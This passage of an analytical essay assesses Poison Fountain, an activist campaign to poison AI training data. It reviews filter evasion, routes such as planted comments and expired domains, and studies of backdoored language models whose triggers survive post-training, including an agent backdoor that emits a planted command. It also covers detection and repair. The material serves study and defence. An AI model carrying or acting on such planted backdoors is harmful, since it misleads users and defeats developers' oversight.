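A commenter in atomic128's thread wrote that developers could detect the poison "trivially" with word statistics, because its predictability and word sequences would differ from those of normal English or code. Zhang and colleagues measured predictability with perplexity, where lower numbers mean more predictable text. Poison Fountain's text had a median of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb's, so a filter that discarded unpredictable text would have favoured the poison. Tests with two larger language models also found the poison more predictable.

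The same method works well on Markov text. Once the researchers had stripped out the page code, a perplexity filter let through only about 1% of Nepenthes pages. In speckx's thread, a supporter of poisoning advised others against using random words because filters easily identify and remove them. That is mostly true of the tarpits. The three text pipelines, none of which uses perplexity, kept between 0% and 6.7% of the pages that the researchers generated with Nepenthes and Iocaine. But 69.1% of the archived pages from the blogger's tarpit survived FineWeb's filters and 63.6% survived C4's. Their text was also Markov output, so even nonsense can get through if the page has the right format.

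Others in the January thread suggested looking for fixed patterns in the poison, or keeping fingerprints of known poisoned pages. Neither works well against a feed that generates a new page each time. Zhang and colleagues tried checking the names in a program against a list of names from real code. They built the list from half of The Stack and tested it on the other half, where it wrongly flagged 61.5% of the genuine names as fake. Programmers make up new names all the time, so a name's absence from the list is very weak evidence that it is fake.

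Developers can block the websites they know are involved, and this may be the most practical defence. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers follow what activists disclose, since all three sources in their table came from public posts. The project has to recruit volunteers more or less in the open, where AI companies can read the same announcements. Blocking won't stop site owners who join quietly, but a handful of such sites can't deliver much poison.

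Supporters of Poison Fountain are right that its code looks normal to a standard pipeline and that no public filter checks whether a page is true. This is the stronger half of their case, and critics dismissed it most often. But a page must be crawled before it can be filtered, and on the available evidence, crawling has limited the number of the project's pages that could reach a training set much more than filtering has.

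### Other routes into training data

Researchers had shown years earlier that outsiders could get material into a large dataset if they knew exactly which pages its users would download. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) examined datasets that consist of links to images. Some of the links led to expired domains, and anyone who bought those domains could decide what later users of the dataset would receive. Poisoning 0.01% of either of two such datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, would have cost about $60, according to Zhang and colleagues. That is about 40,000 of LAION-400M's roughly 400 million images.

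Carlini and colleagues also showed that an attacker could poison training data through Wikipedia, which many developers include. In both cases the attacker knows in advance where the developer will collect data. Poison Fountain's operators don't know this and must wait for crawlers to visit sites that few crawlers may prioritize.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, from July 2026, examines a route that doesn't depend on knowing which pages a developer will use. It estimates how often a comment that an outsider left on somebody else's web page would reach a training set. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

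P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is in the extracted text) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The 3.4% comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in one Common Crawl archive. To get the other two numbers, the researchers replaced genuine comments in stored copies of pages with planted ones averaging 37.5 words. Text extraction kept the planted comment 71.9% of the time. They then applied filters from Olmo 3's pipeline. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed the general rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all three.

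A page picked at random from Common Crawl has an estimated 0.13% chance of accepting comments and having a planted comment make it into the training set. This would be the share of pages poisoned only if somebody tried to comment on every page in the crawl. On this estimate, getting 250 poisoned documents into a training set would take attempts on about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013).

The researchers point out that 0.13% of documents would be a larger share than Wikipedia's, which is 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data. The comparison is loose, because 0.13% is a share of the pages before filtering and Wikipedia's figure is a share of the documents afterwards. Counting documents also makes the planted comments seem more significant than counting tokens would, because a page counts as poisoned even if the comment is only about 50 tokens long and everything else on the page is genuine.

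The estimate is probably also too high because it counts every page with comments as open to outsiders. According to the researchers' breakdown, fewer than a quarter of those pages let people comment without an account. Counting only those would reduce 0.13% to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would remove some comments too, but the team couldn't measure how many because, for good ethical reasons, it didn't post anything on real websites. The team tested only one set of filters.

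The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's pages and found no text advertisements, because browsers load adverts separately after the page arrives. Poisoning training data through adverts would therefore fail because the crawler would not collect the text. The tool on Zhang and colleagues' list that assembled its pages in the browser had much the same problem.

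Poison Fountain has to persuade each website owner to connect a server to its feed, whereas poisoned comments can use the comment sections that already exist on millions of pages. The filters also evaluate a comment together with the article above it. When the researchers left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages survived filtering, not much more than the 5.5% with planted ones. A Poison Fountain page has no genuine article to help it pass the filters, but if it does pass, everything on the page comes from the project.

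## Does the effect of poison last through later training, and would developers notice it?

Whatever a model learns from poisoned pages also has to last through post-training, where developers choose the data themselves. In experiments, some planted behaviours have remained almost unchanged after post-training, while others have nearly disappeared.

### The first experiments

Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested four attacks in 2024, and three persisted through fine-tuning and preference training on clean data. The gibberish backdoor was the most persistent. After this training, some of the chatbots still answered almost every prompt containing the trigger with gibberish.

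The exception was a backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests. After post-training, the trigger did not reliably make poisoned chatbots less safe than clean ones, though it did make many of their answers incoherent. The researchers conclude that safety training overwrote the backdoor. But they suggest that their models, which were trained for only about 5% of a full pretraining run, may have been too weak to learn the backdoor properly.

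The attack without a trigger is the closest to what Poison Fountain does. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, a finished 7-billion-parameter chatbot answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states. So a false statement can outlast post-training. However, the researchers used at least a million tokens of poison to repeat each false comparison, whereas Poison Fountain's known errors each occur only once.

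Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives continued pretraining on clean text. They trained Pythia with three versions of a backdoor that made it switch to German, all of which worked almost perfectly at first. Over at least 1,700 more training steps without poison, the backdoor slowly became less reliable. One version weakened faster than another early on but worked better after 3,000 steps. The researchers did not generalize from these three cases, and they describe earlier findings on post-training as inconclusive.

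### A preference that faded

More recent experiments have given clearer but conflicting results. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues estimated how often planted comments reach training sets and also tested how such comments affect a model. They planted a preference for one company over a competitor, using three pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They pretrained models of five sizes on web text containing some of this poison, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations.

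To measure the preference, the researchers gave each model pairs of statements that were identical except that the company names were swapped. The score is how often the model gave a higher probability to the statement favouring the planted company. Clean models scored slightly above 50%. For models with 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the table shows how many percentage points higher they scored than clean models of the same size.

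| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The larger models kept less of the preference, even though they were trained on more poison. At 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest model's training data included about 52 million poisoned tokens, and the smallest model's included about 2.6 million.

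The 2.6-point shift that remained in the largest model amounts to one or two answers out of the 60 test questions, and the shift was about the same (2.3 points) when the poison was a hundred times rarer. This looks rather like noise, but the fine-tuned models leaned towards the planted company at every size and poison rate, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

These figures come from poison written as conversations between a user and an assistant. Graf and colleagues also tested a version that read more like ordinary text, as Poison Fountain's pages do. In the largest model, this version caused a shift of 18.2 points after pretraining, but fine-tuning removed it (−0.3 points).

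### A backdoor that stayed

Hu and colleagues put their agents through a fuller version of post-training, using only data without poison. They fine-tuned the agents on about 144,000 examples, roughly half of them command-line tasks. They then used about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers for preference training, and 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning.

With 32 attempts per task, the more effective version of the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 92.0% of tasks after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. In a single attempt on the finished agent, it succeeded 50.9% of the time on average, ranging from 37.2% to 61.8% across three training runs. The version with the less effective trigger succeeded on 10.5% of tasks and in 1.8% of single attempts.

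Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective. Right after pretraining, the same attack succeeded on only 30.2% of tasks on average, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Fine-tuning taught it that format, which allowed the backdoor to work on more tasks.

The poisoned agents otherwise seemed normal. When tested on ordinary command-line tasks, they never produced the planted command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents chose the right program to run 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned one.

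### Why the two results differ

After fine-tuning, the preference had faded and was weaker in larger models, but the backdoor remained and was stronger in larger models. Both results probably depend on whether the clean data covers the situations in which the planted behaviour appears.

The same distinction helped to reconcile the earlier results on the number and share of poisoned examples. People ordinarily ask chatbots about cars and vaccines, so a model could learn to answer such questions from clean conversations even if few of them mentioned the companies. But the clean tasks given to the agents never contained the trigger, so the model had no examples to correct the planted response. Hu and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

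This could also explain the effect of size. Larger models tend to learn more from the same data, so they learn more from the correction when the clean data opposes the poison and retain the poison better when it doesn't. The backdoor for harmful requests also fits this explanation, even though it had a trigger. Safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, and those requests are close to the situations the poison covered.

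The explanation isn't complete, because clean training can weaken a backdoor without including the trigger. The slow decline in Pythia is one example. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also found that clean fine-tuning cut the success of a backdoor in coding agents from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and that most of the remaining effect survived reinforcement learning. A model uses the same parameters for many behaviours, so changing one behaviour can disturb another.

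Some behaviour that doesn't depend on a trigger also lasts. *Alignment Pretraining* added stories, articles and other text about AI systems to the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, at about 1% of tokens, then asked the models to choose between good and bad actions. Text about well-behaved AI systems cut the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. After post-training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given this text still made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model without the extra text.

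Text about badly behaved AI systems had a much smaller effect. It raised the share of bad choices from 45% to 51%, and after post-training, the model trained on this text made fewer bad choices than the one trained without it. The researchers suggest that learning about a bad behaviour early may make it easier to train out of a model. If this were also true of faulty code, a little exposure might even help, but nobody seems to have tested that.

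### Wrong code and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning that rewards code for passing tests should discourage bad code more directly than ordinary fine-tuning does, because a program with a misplaced minus sign usually fails a test of its output.

In one common method, the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The software then computes

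Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

and makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can therefore remove an error only if the model sometimes gets the answer right.

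A model that has read one faulty program for every thousand correct ones will usually write correct code, so later training has plenty of correct attempts to strengthen. But if nearly all the pages about a rarely documented library are wrong, the model may produce no correct attempts for that training to strengthen.

There is no direct evidence on code like Poison Fountain's, but Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) ran a similar experiment with school mathematics in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They took correct solutions and inserted errors of the kinds that models really make, such as multiplying instead of dividing or using a number that came from nowhere. They carried each error through the rest of the solution. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 361 datasets with different kinds and proportions of errors, then applied reinforcement learning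 that rewarded correct final answers.

After fine-tuning alone, the model, given two attempts at each test problem, solved 43.6% if all the solutions it trained on were correct, and 13.8% on average if all were corrupted. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 60% in both cases. Even with the worst of the corrupted datasets, it was only 1.8 points behind the model trained on correct solutions.

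Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model how to lay out a solution, and that reinforcement learning taught it how to find the answer. The model did much worse (35.0%) with reinforcement learning alone, so fine-tuning it on wrong solutions first was better than skipping fine-tuning.

This is encouraging for developers, but the errors came after clean pretraining, so the model had already learned correct arithmetic and could return to it. Poison Fountain's errors would be in the pretraining data itself. The reinforcement learning also used the same kind of problem that the model was tested on, but a developer can't write tests for everything people will ask a model to program.

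In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) controlled the pretraining data, training small models on mathematical solutions in several distinctive formats. They then applied reinforcement learning and tracked which format the models used. The models quickly settled on one, usually the format in which they had been most accurate. One model first used the less accurate format for 62% of its answers, then switched almost entirely to the more accurate one.

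However, when the researchers doubled the amount of the less accurate format in the pretraining data, the model settled on that format and its overall accuracy fell. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning teaches a model to use the best reasoning pattern it already knows for each problem. These experiments compared whole styles of solution rather than correct and faulty code, but they suggest that reinforcement learning would normally suppress a rare faulty pattern and might fail to suppress a very common one.

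Tests also miss some faults. A wrong figure for the Earth's radius affects a model's reward only if a test depends on it, and most programming exercises don't use it. Reinforcement learning can also introduce new faults. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) found in *PreciseCoder* that rewarding models only for passing tests raised their pass rates but taught them to see bugs in correct code.

### Would developers see the damage?

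Developers can run benchmarks on the versions of a model that they save during training, called checkpoints. How small a decline they can detect depends partly on the number of questions. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / N).

A score of 70% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 2 points, so a developer could not be confident that a gap of less than about 4 points was real. With 10,000 questions, that threshold falls to about 1.3 points. Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but differences between training runs make it less precise.

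The average penalty on clean text can reveal smaller changes because developers can measure it over millions of tokens. Ru and colleagues detected a rise of only 0.2% in this penalty from random noise. But neither measure identifies the cause. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, data and training method, so poison might appear only as a smaller improvement than expected.

Developers can isolate the effect of one data source by training models with and without it. *Alignment Pretraining* did this with its four main models, each of which took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced AI chip. Retraining a leading model for every doubtful source would be far too expensive, so developers rely on small trials.

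Tests on small models can understate the effect of poison, though. At a poison rate of 0.001% of tokens, the preference that Graf and colleagues planted shifted the smallest pretrained model by 3.0 points and the largest by 11.2, almost four times as much. The command-line backdoor was also far weaker in the smallest agent than in the largest.

A developer would also have to suspect a source before running a trial with and without it, and Poison Fountain's output doesn't arrive as one labelled collection that the developer could leave out.

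### Finding the source and repairing the model

If a model makes a suspicious mistake, a developer can search the training data for it. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) did this for Java bugs, each a single faulty statement that programmers had later corrected. They used an index to check whether the faulty version, the corrected version or both were in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. The index takes up 90 gigabytes, compared with 68 terabytes for the collection, and a search is almost instant.

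The training data contained neither the faulty code nor the correction for 67% of the bugs. When the researchers asked several code models to complete the programs, the models reproduced the faulty line far more often than the correction. This happened more when the training data contained only the bug, and having only the correction in the data helped very little. However, some measures based on the models' probabilities still favored the corrected code, even when only the bug was in the data.

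So faulty code in training data is associated with faulty output, at least before reinforcement learning, and developers can sometimes find the code responsible. But the method requires a particular line to look for. If a thousand different Poison Fountain pages made a model slightly more prone to sign errors, no single line would explain the change. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, 2026), a review of 114 papers on the quality of code models and their training data, lists tracing faults back to particular data as an unsolved problem.

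Ordinary code also has many faults, so a few more are hard to spot. *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) found quality problems in about 5% of Python functions in public code datasets. An earlier study it discusses reported between 39% and 97%, so the figure depends heavily on what counts as a problem.

Developers might find Poison Fountain more easily by looking at where text comes from. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls to find newly planted comments. A participating site serves a different page on every visit, so its text should change completely between crawls. Some legitimate pages, such as newspaper front pages, also change this way, but technical documentation rarely does.

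Once a developer has identified a bad source, the simplest remedy is to remove it before the next pretraining run. Returning to an earlier checkpoint is quicker, but it works best if the source entered late in training, because pages scattered through the whole pretraining set will already have affected most earlier checkpoints.

Developers can also repair a model without knowing where a fault came from. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) describes collecting a model's failures, choosing pretraining text that matches them, and training on a small amount of it before reinforcement learning. In 10 of 11 comparisons, this worked better than training on the same amount of text chosen without regard to the failures. The advantage was small, about 2 points in the main mathematics tests.

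*RESCUE* (2026) reports repairing five patterns of error one after another in finished models. In one model, average performance on other tests barely changed (from 66.6% to 66.3%). In another, accuracy on a set of harder mathematics problems fell from 48% to 42%. A developer who finds a weakness therefore doesn't necessarily have to retrain the model from scratch, though repairs can have side effects.

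Backdoors are harder to deal with because a developer first has to know that one exists. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data and check whether they survive to the end of training. This would show how vulnerable the whole training process is, but it would not find backdoors planted by anyone else.

### The dilemma for activists

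These findings suggest that anyone trying to sabotage language models faces a trade-off between avoiding notice and affecting ordinary users. A backdoor has no effect on ordinary prompts, so it can escape notice in tests but doesn't affect ordinary users. General degradation does affect them, but if it is large enough to matter, it should also show up in tests, and developers can then respond.

Whether this dilemma holds depends on which effects count as important. If poison caused one extra wrong answer in every thousand, a benchmark of 1,000 questions would not reveal it, but a service that gives a billion answers a day would give a million extra wrong ones. Some of those could harm people. However, Poison Fountain aims to slow the development of AI, and such a small decline would hardly do that. The dilemma therefore gives more reason to think the project will fail than to think it is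 harmless.

Activists might have more success with damage that developers could detect but don't look for. The models in the medical study gave more harmful advice and still did well on medical benchmarks. Standard tests would also be unlikely to reveal a slight preference for Boeing over Airbus. They could also miss damage to a model's performance with a little-used programming library or in a language with little text online. Graf and colleagues warn that poison could make up a larger share of the text in such languages, so people who train models for them are more exposed.

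This is a real gap, but Poison Fountain is poorly placed to use it. If a subject has 100 accurate pages, 100 faulty pages would have to survive filtering to make up half the text on it. Doing the same for 10,000 of the many subjects in the feed would take a million faulty pages, and Common Crawl stored 14 pages from the feed in six months. The published samples are also in English, the language with the most good text to outweigh them.

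About half of the feed is programming, where users often discover mistakes quickly because they run the code. Mistakes that produce plausible but wrong numbers can go unnoticed for much longer, especially in specialised scientific work where few people know what the answer should be.

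## Has web poison harmed any deployed model?

Soon after Poison Fountain appeared, Landymore (2026) wrote in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that it was not yet clear how many websites would adopt it or whether AI companies could easily remove its output. Eleven months later, there still seems to be no public case of Poison Fountain, or any similar campaign, measurably worsening a released model. The leading AI companies don't appear to have commented on the project.

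People have nevertheless reported many successes for "AI poisoning", mostly involving chatbots that search the web. Such a chatbot can repeat false claims from a page it has just found, even though its model hasn't changed.

### What the lack of a documented case can show

Suppose that poison had harmed a released model, and let d be the probability that somebody would have documented this publicly by now. If nobody publishes convincing reports of harm that didn't happen, then by Bayes' rule

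odds of harm, given no report = earlier odds of harm × (1 − d).

The lack of a report cuts the odds by 90% if d is 90%, but by only 10% if d is 10%.

If Poison Fountain had harmed a deployed model, the public probably wouldn't know. The leading companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't compare models trained with and without the project's pages. A company might miss a small decline in its own tests, and it would have little reason to announce any damage it found.

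It is also early to look for harm. Olmo 3 came out about a year after the last of its web crawls. At that pace, models trained on what Common Crawl collected in the first half of 2026 would appear in the first half of 2027. Companies with their own crawlers may be faster, but many models released in 2026 probably learned mostly from text older than Poison Fountain.

Meanwhile, the strongest models kept improving. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, reported in a brief of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

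This is good evidence that poison hasn't caused a large general decline in the leading models. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows what the same models would have scored with cleaner data. A loss of half a point would equal about two weeks of progress, which is too small to detect in the trend. An average over many benchmarks could also hide serious damage on a narrow subject.

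### Search effects and training effects

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website about which tech journalists are best at eating hot dogs. He invented a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google's search results were repeating his claims, though Anthropic's Claude was not. Schneier (2026), a security expert, introduced the story in *Poisoning AI Training Data* by remarking that creating a website is all it takes to poison AI training data.

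But Germain hadn't poisoned any training data. When these chatbots search the web, software finds pages related to the question and adds their text to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then computes

P(answer | question, retrieved pages; θ),

where θ stands for its parameters. Training on poison changes θ. A search that finds a false page changes only the retrieved pages, and a model with perfectly good parameters may still repeat what they say.

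The speed of the hoax suggests that chatbots picked it up through web search rather than training. Less than four hours after Schneier's post went up, a reader commented with an answer from the chatbot Grok that already mentioned the post. No company retrains a model that quickly. When Germain later edited his article, the chatbots' answers seemed to change with it.

The subject also made the hoax easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that hardly anybody searches for it, so Germain had little competition. Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos then published an article naming herself champion, but it didn't work. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that his version won because several other pages repeated it, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

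In a similar case, DuckDuckGo's AI produced a false report of Donald Trump's death. The Reddit group r/poisonai, which started in January 2026, posts absurd stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. One example in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* is a supposed official ruling that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup. In June, members circulated a story that Trump had died of rabies on the 7th after Vice President JD Vance bit him.

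DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, then gave users the false answer that Trump was dead. According to *Incident 1644* in the AI Incident Database, which dates the case to 25 June, the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. So the joke had spread from Reddit to a page that looked like news before Search Assist used it. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature and corrected the answer.

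DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that Search Assist generates its answers from the web pages it cites, so the company could fix the problem without training a new model. Gray, however, wrote that DuckDuckGo's language model had "absorbed" the story, and the OECD's AI-generated entry *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) treats the case as evidence that AI systems are vulnerable to data poisoning.

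Several checks can help to tell the two effects apart:

| Check | Search effect | Training effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time from publication to false answer | Hours or days | Usually months, and only in a newly trained model |
| Same question with web search switched off | False answer normally disappears | False answer can remain |
| Removal or correction of the page | Answer recovers once the search results change | The released model stays the same |
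| Event invented after the model's training data ends | Model can repeat it | Model can't have learned it |

Switching off search is the most direct of these, although not every product allows it. Citations are a weaker guide. Germain points out that AI answers sometimes link to pages that don't contain the information, and a chatbot may have searched even if it gives no link.

A page that misleads a chatbot's search tool can also end up in training data if a crawler later collects it, but this isn't automatic. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website, reportedly made by an advertising firm working for the Israeli government, that published about 100 reports in nine days under the name of a fake think tank. The column warns that once a chatbot takes in such material, the company keeps it forever and it becomes part of the training data.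 But the reports would still have to get through crawling and curation before a model could learn from them.

Misleading web pages can cause harm through AI search even if they don't change the model's parameters. Germain found AI answers about health that drew on a fake study from a company selling a medical product, and financial answers that relied on sponsored content. People who trust such answers may lose money or make bad medical decisions.

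Poison Fountain might also affect AI web search, and a commenter in atomic128's thread expected it to affect search more than training. If a chatbot's search tool visited a participating site and the site treated the tool as a crawler, the chatbot could receive a faulty program and pass it on to a user. Nobody seems to have reported such a case.

### Propaganda in Common Crawl

The best evidence that a sustained campaign can reach training data is *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit published in April 2026 by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The audit mainly concerns Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of articles. DFRLab is almost certain that the network intends to influence language models.

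The researchers first checked Common Crawl's index for addresses from the network's English-language site. In November 2024, Common Crawl held 37 of the site's articles. A year later it held about 40,000, partly because the site is easy for crawlers to navigate.

They then looked for signs that a model had learned propaganda from the web. They used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters and no post-training. They gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the original text. Long exact continuations are very unlikely by chance. A model with a 50% chance of guessing each token correctly would get 100 in a row right about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

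Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles, so the researchers tested older material from other campaigns instead.

| Material | What Common Crawl held | What Llama reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English-language site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | No adequate test possible |
| An article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | The article, almost word for word |
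| "Reliable Russian News", part of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Nothing |
| Pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms that distribute state media | Pages without their article text | Nothing |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release about the Iraq War | Readable text | The press release, almost word for word |

The RT result is good evidence that propaganda got past a large company's filters and into a model, but it doesn't show that Common Crawl was the source. DFRLab thinks the repeated archiving probably explains why Llama memorised the article, but Meta removes duplicates before training, so copies or quotations on other websites may also have contributed.

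A model can recite the rest of an article promoting a conspiracy theory when given its first sentence, yet answer accurately when asked whether the theory is true. DFRLab did not test whether the RT article changed a finished chatbot's answers.

The failure with Reliable Russian News shows that a model may not learn a campaign's text well enough to repeat it, even when thousands of the campaign's pages have been archived. The failure doesn't prove that Meta had filtered the pages out. Models mainly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so an article could influence a model slightly even if the model can't recite it.

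Some of DFRLab's conclusions go beyond the evidence from these tests. It predicts that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew models' answers about Russian foreign policy, and says that only complete retraining can fix a poisoned model. The prediction may be right, but nobody has tested a model trained on the 40,000 pages. In other experiments, researchers have corrected some faults in trained models without retraining them from scratch.

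### Pravda and Poison Fountain compared

Both campaigns use machines to produce more text than people could write. But Common Crawl collected about 1,400 times as many English Pravda pages per month as documents from Poison Fountain's own feed (roughly 40,000 in a year, compared with 14 in six months). The real gap may be smaller, because the Poison Fountain count leaves out volunteers' sites that nobody has identified.

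Even Pravda's total is tiny next to the roughly two billion pages in a single crawl. If 40,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each all survived filtering, they would contribute 40 million tokens, or about 0.0007% of a training set the size of Olmo 3's.

Pravda has an easier task, though. It wants models to give particular answers on a limited number of subjects, and it can repeat the same claim in many articles, whereas Poison Fountain's known errors cover many subjects and don't repeat.

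Pravda could also succeed without affecting a model's ordinary abilities, which Poison Fountain aims to damage. The Pravda audit therefore makes it more plausible that outsiders can put text into training sets, but is little evidence that they can make models worse in general.

### Costs, caution and trust

Activists could also hurt AI companies without making any model worse, for example by trapping their crawlers in tarpits. But page limits reduce this harm, and Poison Fountain isn't mainly designed to waste crawlers' time.

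Xe Iaso, who created Anubis, a program that protects websites from AI crawlers, compares poisoning training data to urinating in the ocean. According to The Decoder, Iaso argues that the tactic has little effect on huge datasets and uses far more resources than it saves, and that large companies have enough computing power to filter out the poison. Anubis instead makes each automated visit more expensive. heise online's *Like peeing in the sea* points out that Iaso runs a company offering this alternative and so has an interest in the argument. The ocean comparison reasonably describes errors scattered across the whole web, but it doesn't fit a backdoor or poison aimed at an obscure subject.

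Better filtering could cost more than wasted crawling. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers verify the libraries that programs load, how the programs behave and the factual claims in text. If a language model could check text for 10 cents per million tokens, checking 5.93 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's training set, would cost about $590,000. That would be a small expense for a leading company but a serious one for a university group. Developers who ran this check before their other filters would have to check much more text.

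Such checks would also catch ordinary mistakes, which are far more common on the web than the ones Poison Fountain plants. A developer who added them because of the project might end up with a better model than before.

Supporters reply that raising developers' costs is itself a success. In atomic128's thread, one participant said that poisoning would make data curation more expensive even if developers knew how to avoid the damage. Another welcomed anything that pushed companies to crawl more carefully, because repeated visits to unchanged pages raise small websites' bandwidth bills. This aim is more modest than stopping machine intelligence, and activists could achieve it without damaging any model.

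It is hard to tell whether Poison Fountain has raised anyone's costs. Developers already had to filter spam and machine-written text, and none appears to have reported spending more because of the project. A commenter said that extra costs matter little while investors are willing to cover them. They might matter more once AI companies have to show a profit.

Greater caution about the open web is equally hard to attribute to Poison Fountain. According to research that Zhang and colleagues cite, more than 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in the C4 dataset became fully closed to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. That was well before Poison Fountain began, and website owners had other reasons to block crawlers, including copyright and bandwidth.

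Trust in language models may be the easiest thing for activists to damage, because publicity can reduce it even if the poison never reaches a model. One supporter on Hacker News wrote that a loss of trust in the models could not come soon enough. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that he expects people to rely less on AI for information as the web fills with machine-written text. Neither statement is a measurement of trust, and it would be hard to tell how much of any decline was due to activists rather than to the mistakes chatbots make anyway.

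Lower trust would not necessarily be bad for users. A critic in atomic128's thread worried that somebody might die after following poisoned medical advice, and a supporter replied that relying on a language model for such advice was already unsafe. That is a good reason to warn people about chatbots, but it hardly justifies making the advice worse when many people will follow it anyway.

### Who would bear the damage?

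The large laboratories that Poison Fountain opposes are probably the best protected, because they can pay for filtering, license other data, run more tests and repair or replace a faulty model.

DFRLab expects smaller developers and developers of open models to depend more on public web archives and to filter the text less strictly. They haven't necessarily all taken in Poison Fountain's pages, since FineWeb, for example, was publicly released before the project began. But a small team that builds a new training set from recent crawls may lack the staff and money to check it closely.

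TechRadar makes a similar point about the specialised systems that hospitals, banks and government agencies use. These often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks, so the same number of false documents could make up a much larger share of the data. Those documents would still have to get into the datasets, which may come from internal records or licensed sources rather than the web.

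Speakers of languages with little text online face a related risk. DFRLab expects propaganda to distort models more in languages other than English. A researcher interviewed by Fortune (2025) worried that an attacker could deliberately train a model to be less helpful when it detects a particular language or cultural interest. He noted that a slightly impaired model is harder to detect than one that refuses to respond. Poison Fountain's published samples are in English, so these dangers come mainly from other campaigns.

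Poison and jokes also burden the websites that host them. Reddit told Gray that it now uses language models to detect coordinated fake activity, and that recent improvements had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. It has taken no action against r/poisonai because it considers the group clearly satirical. Most human readers would presumably agree, but DuckDuckGo's search tool treated the story about Trump as news.

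If faulty code did get through to a finished model, its users would suffer first. A programmer might lose an afternoon to a program that stopped running, while an unnoticed wrong number could harm people who had never used the model. The company would lose something only if enough users traced the error to its model and complained or went elsewhere.
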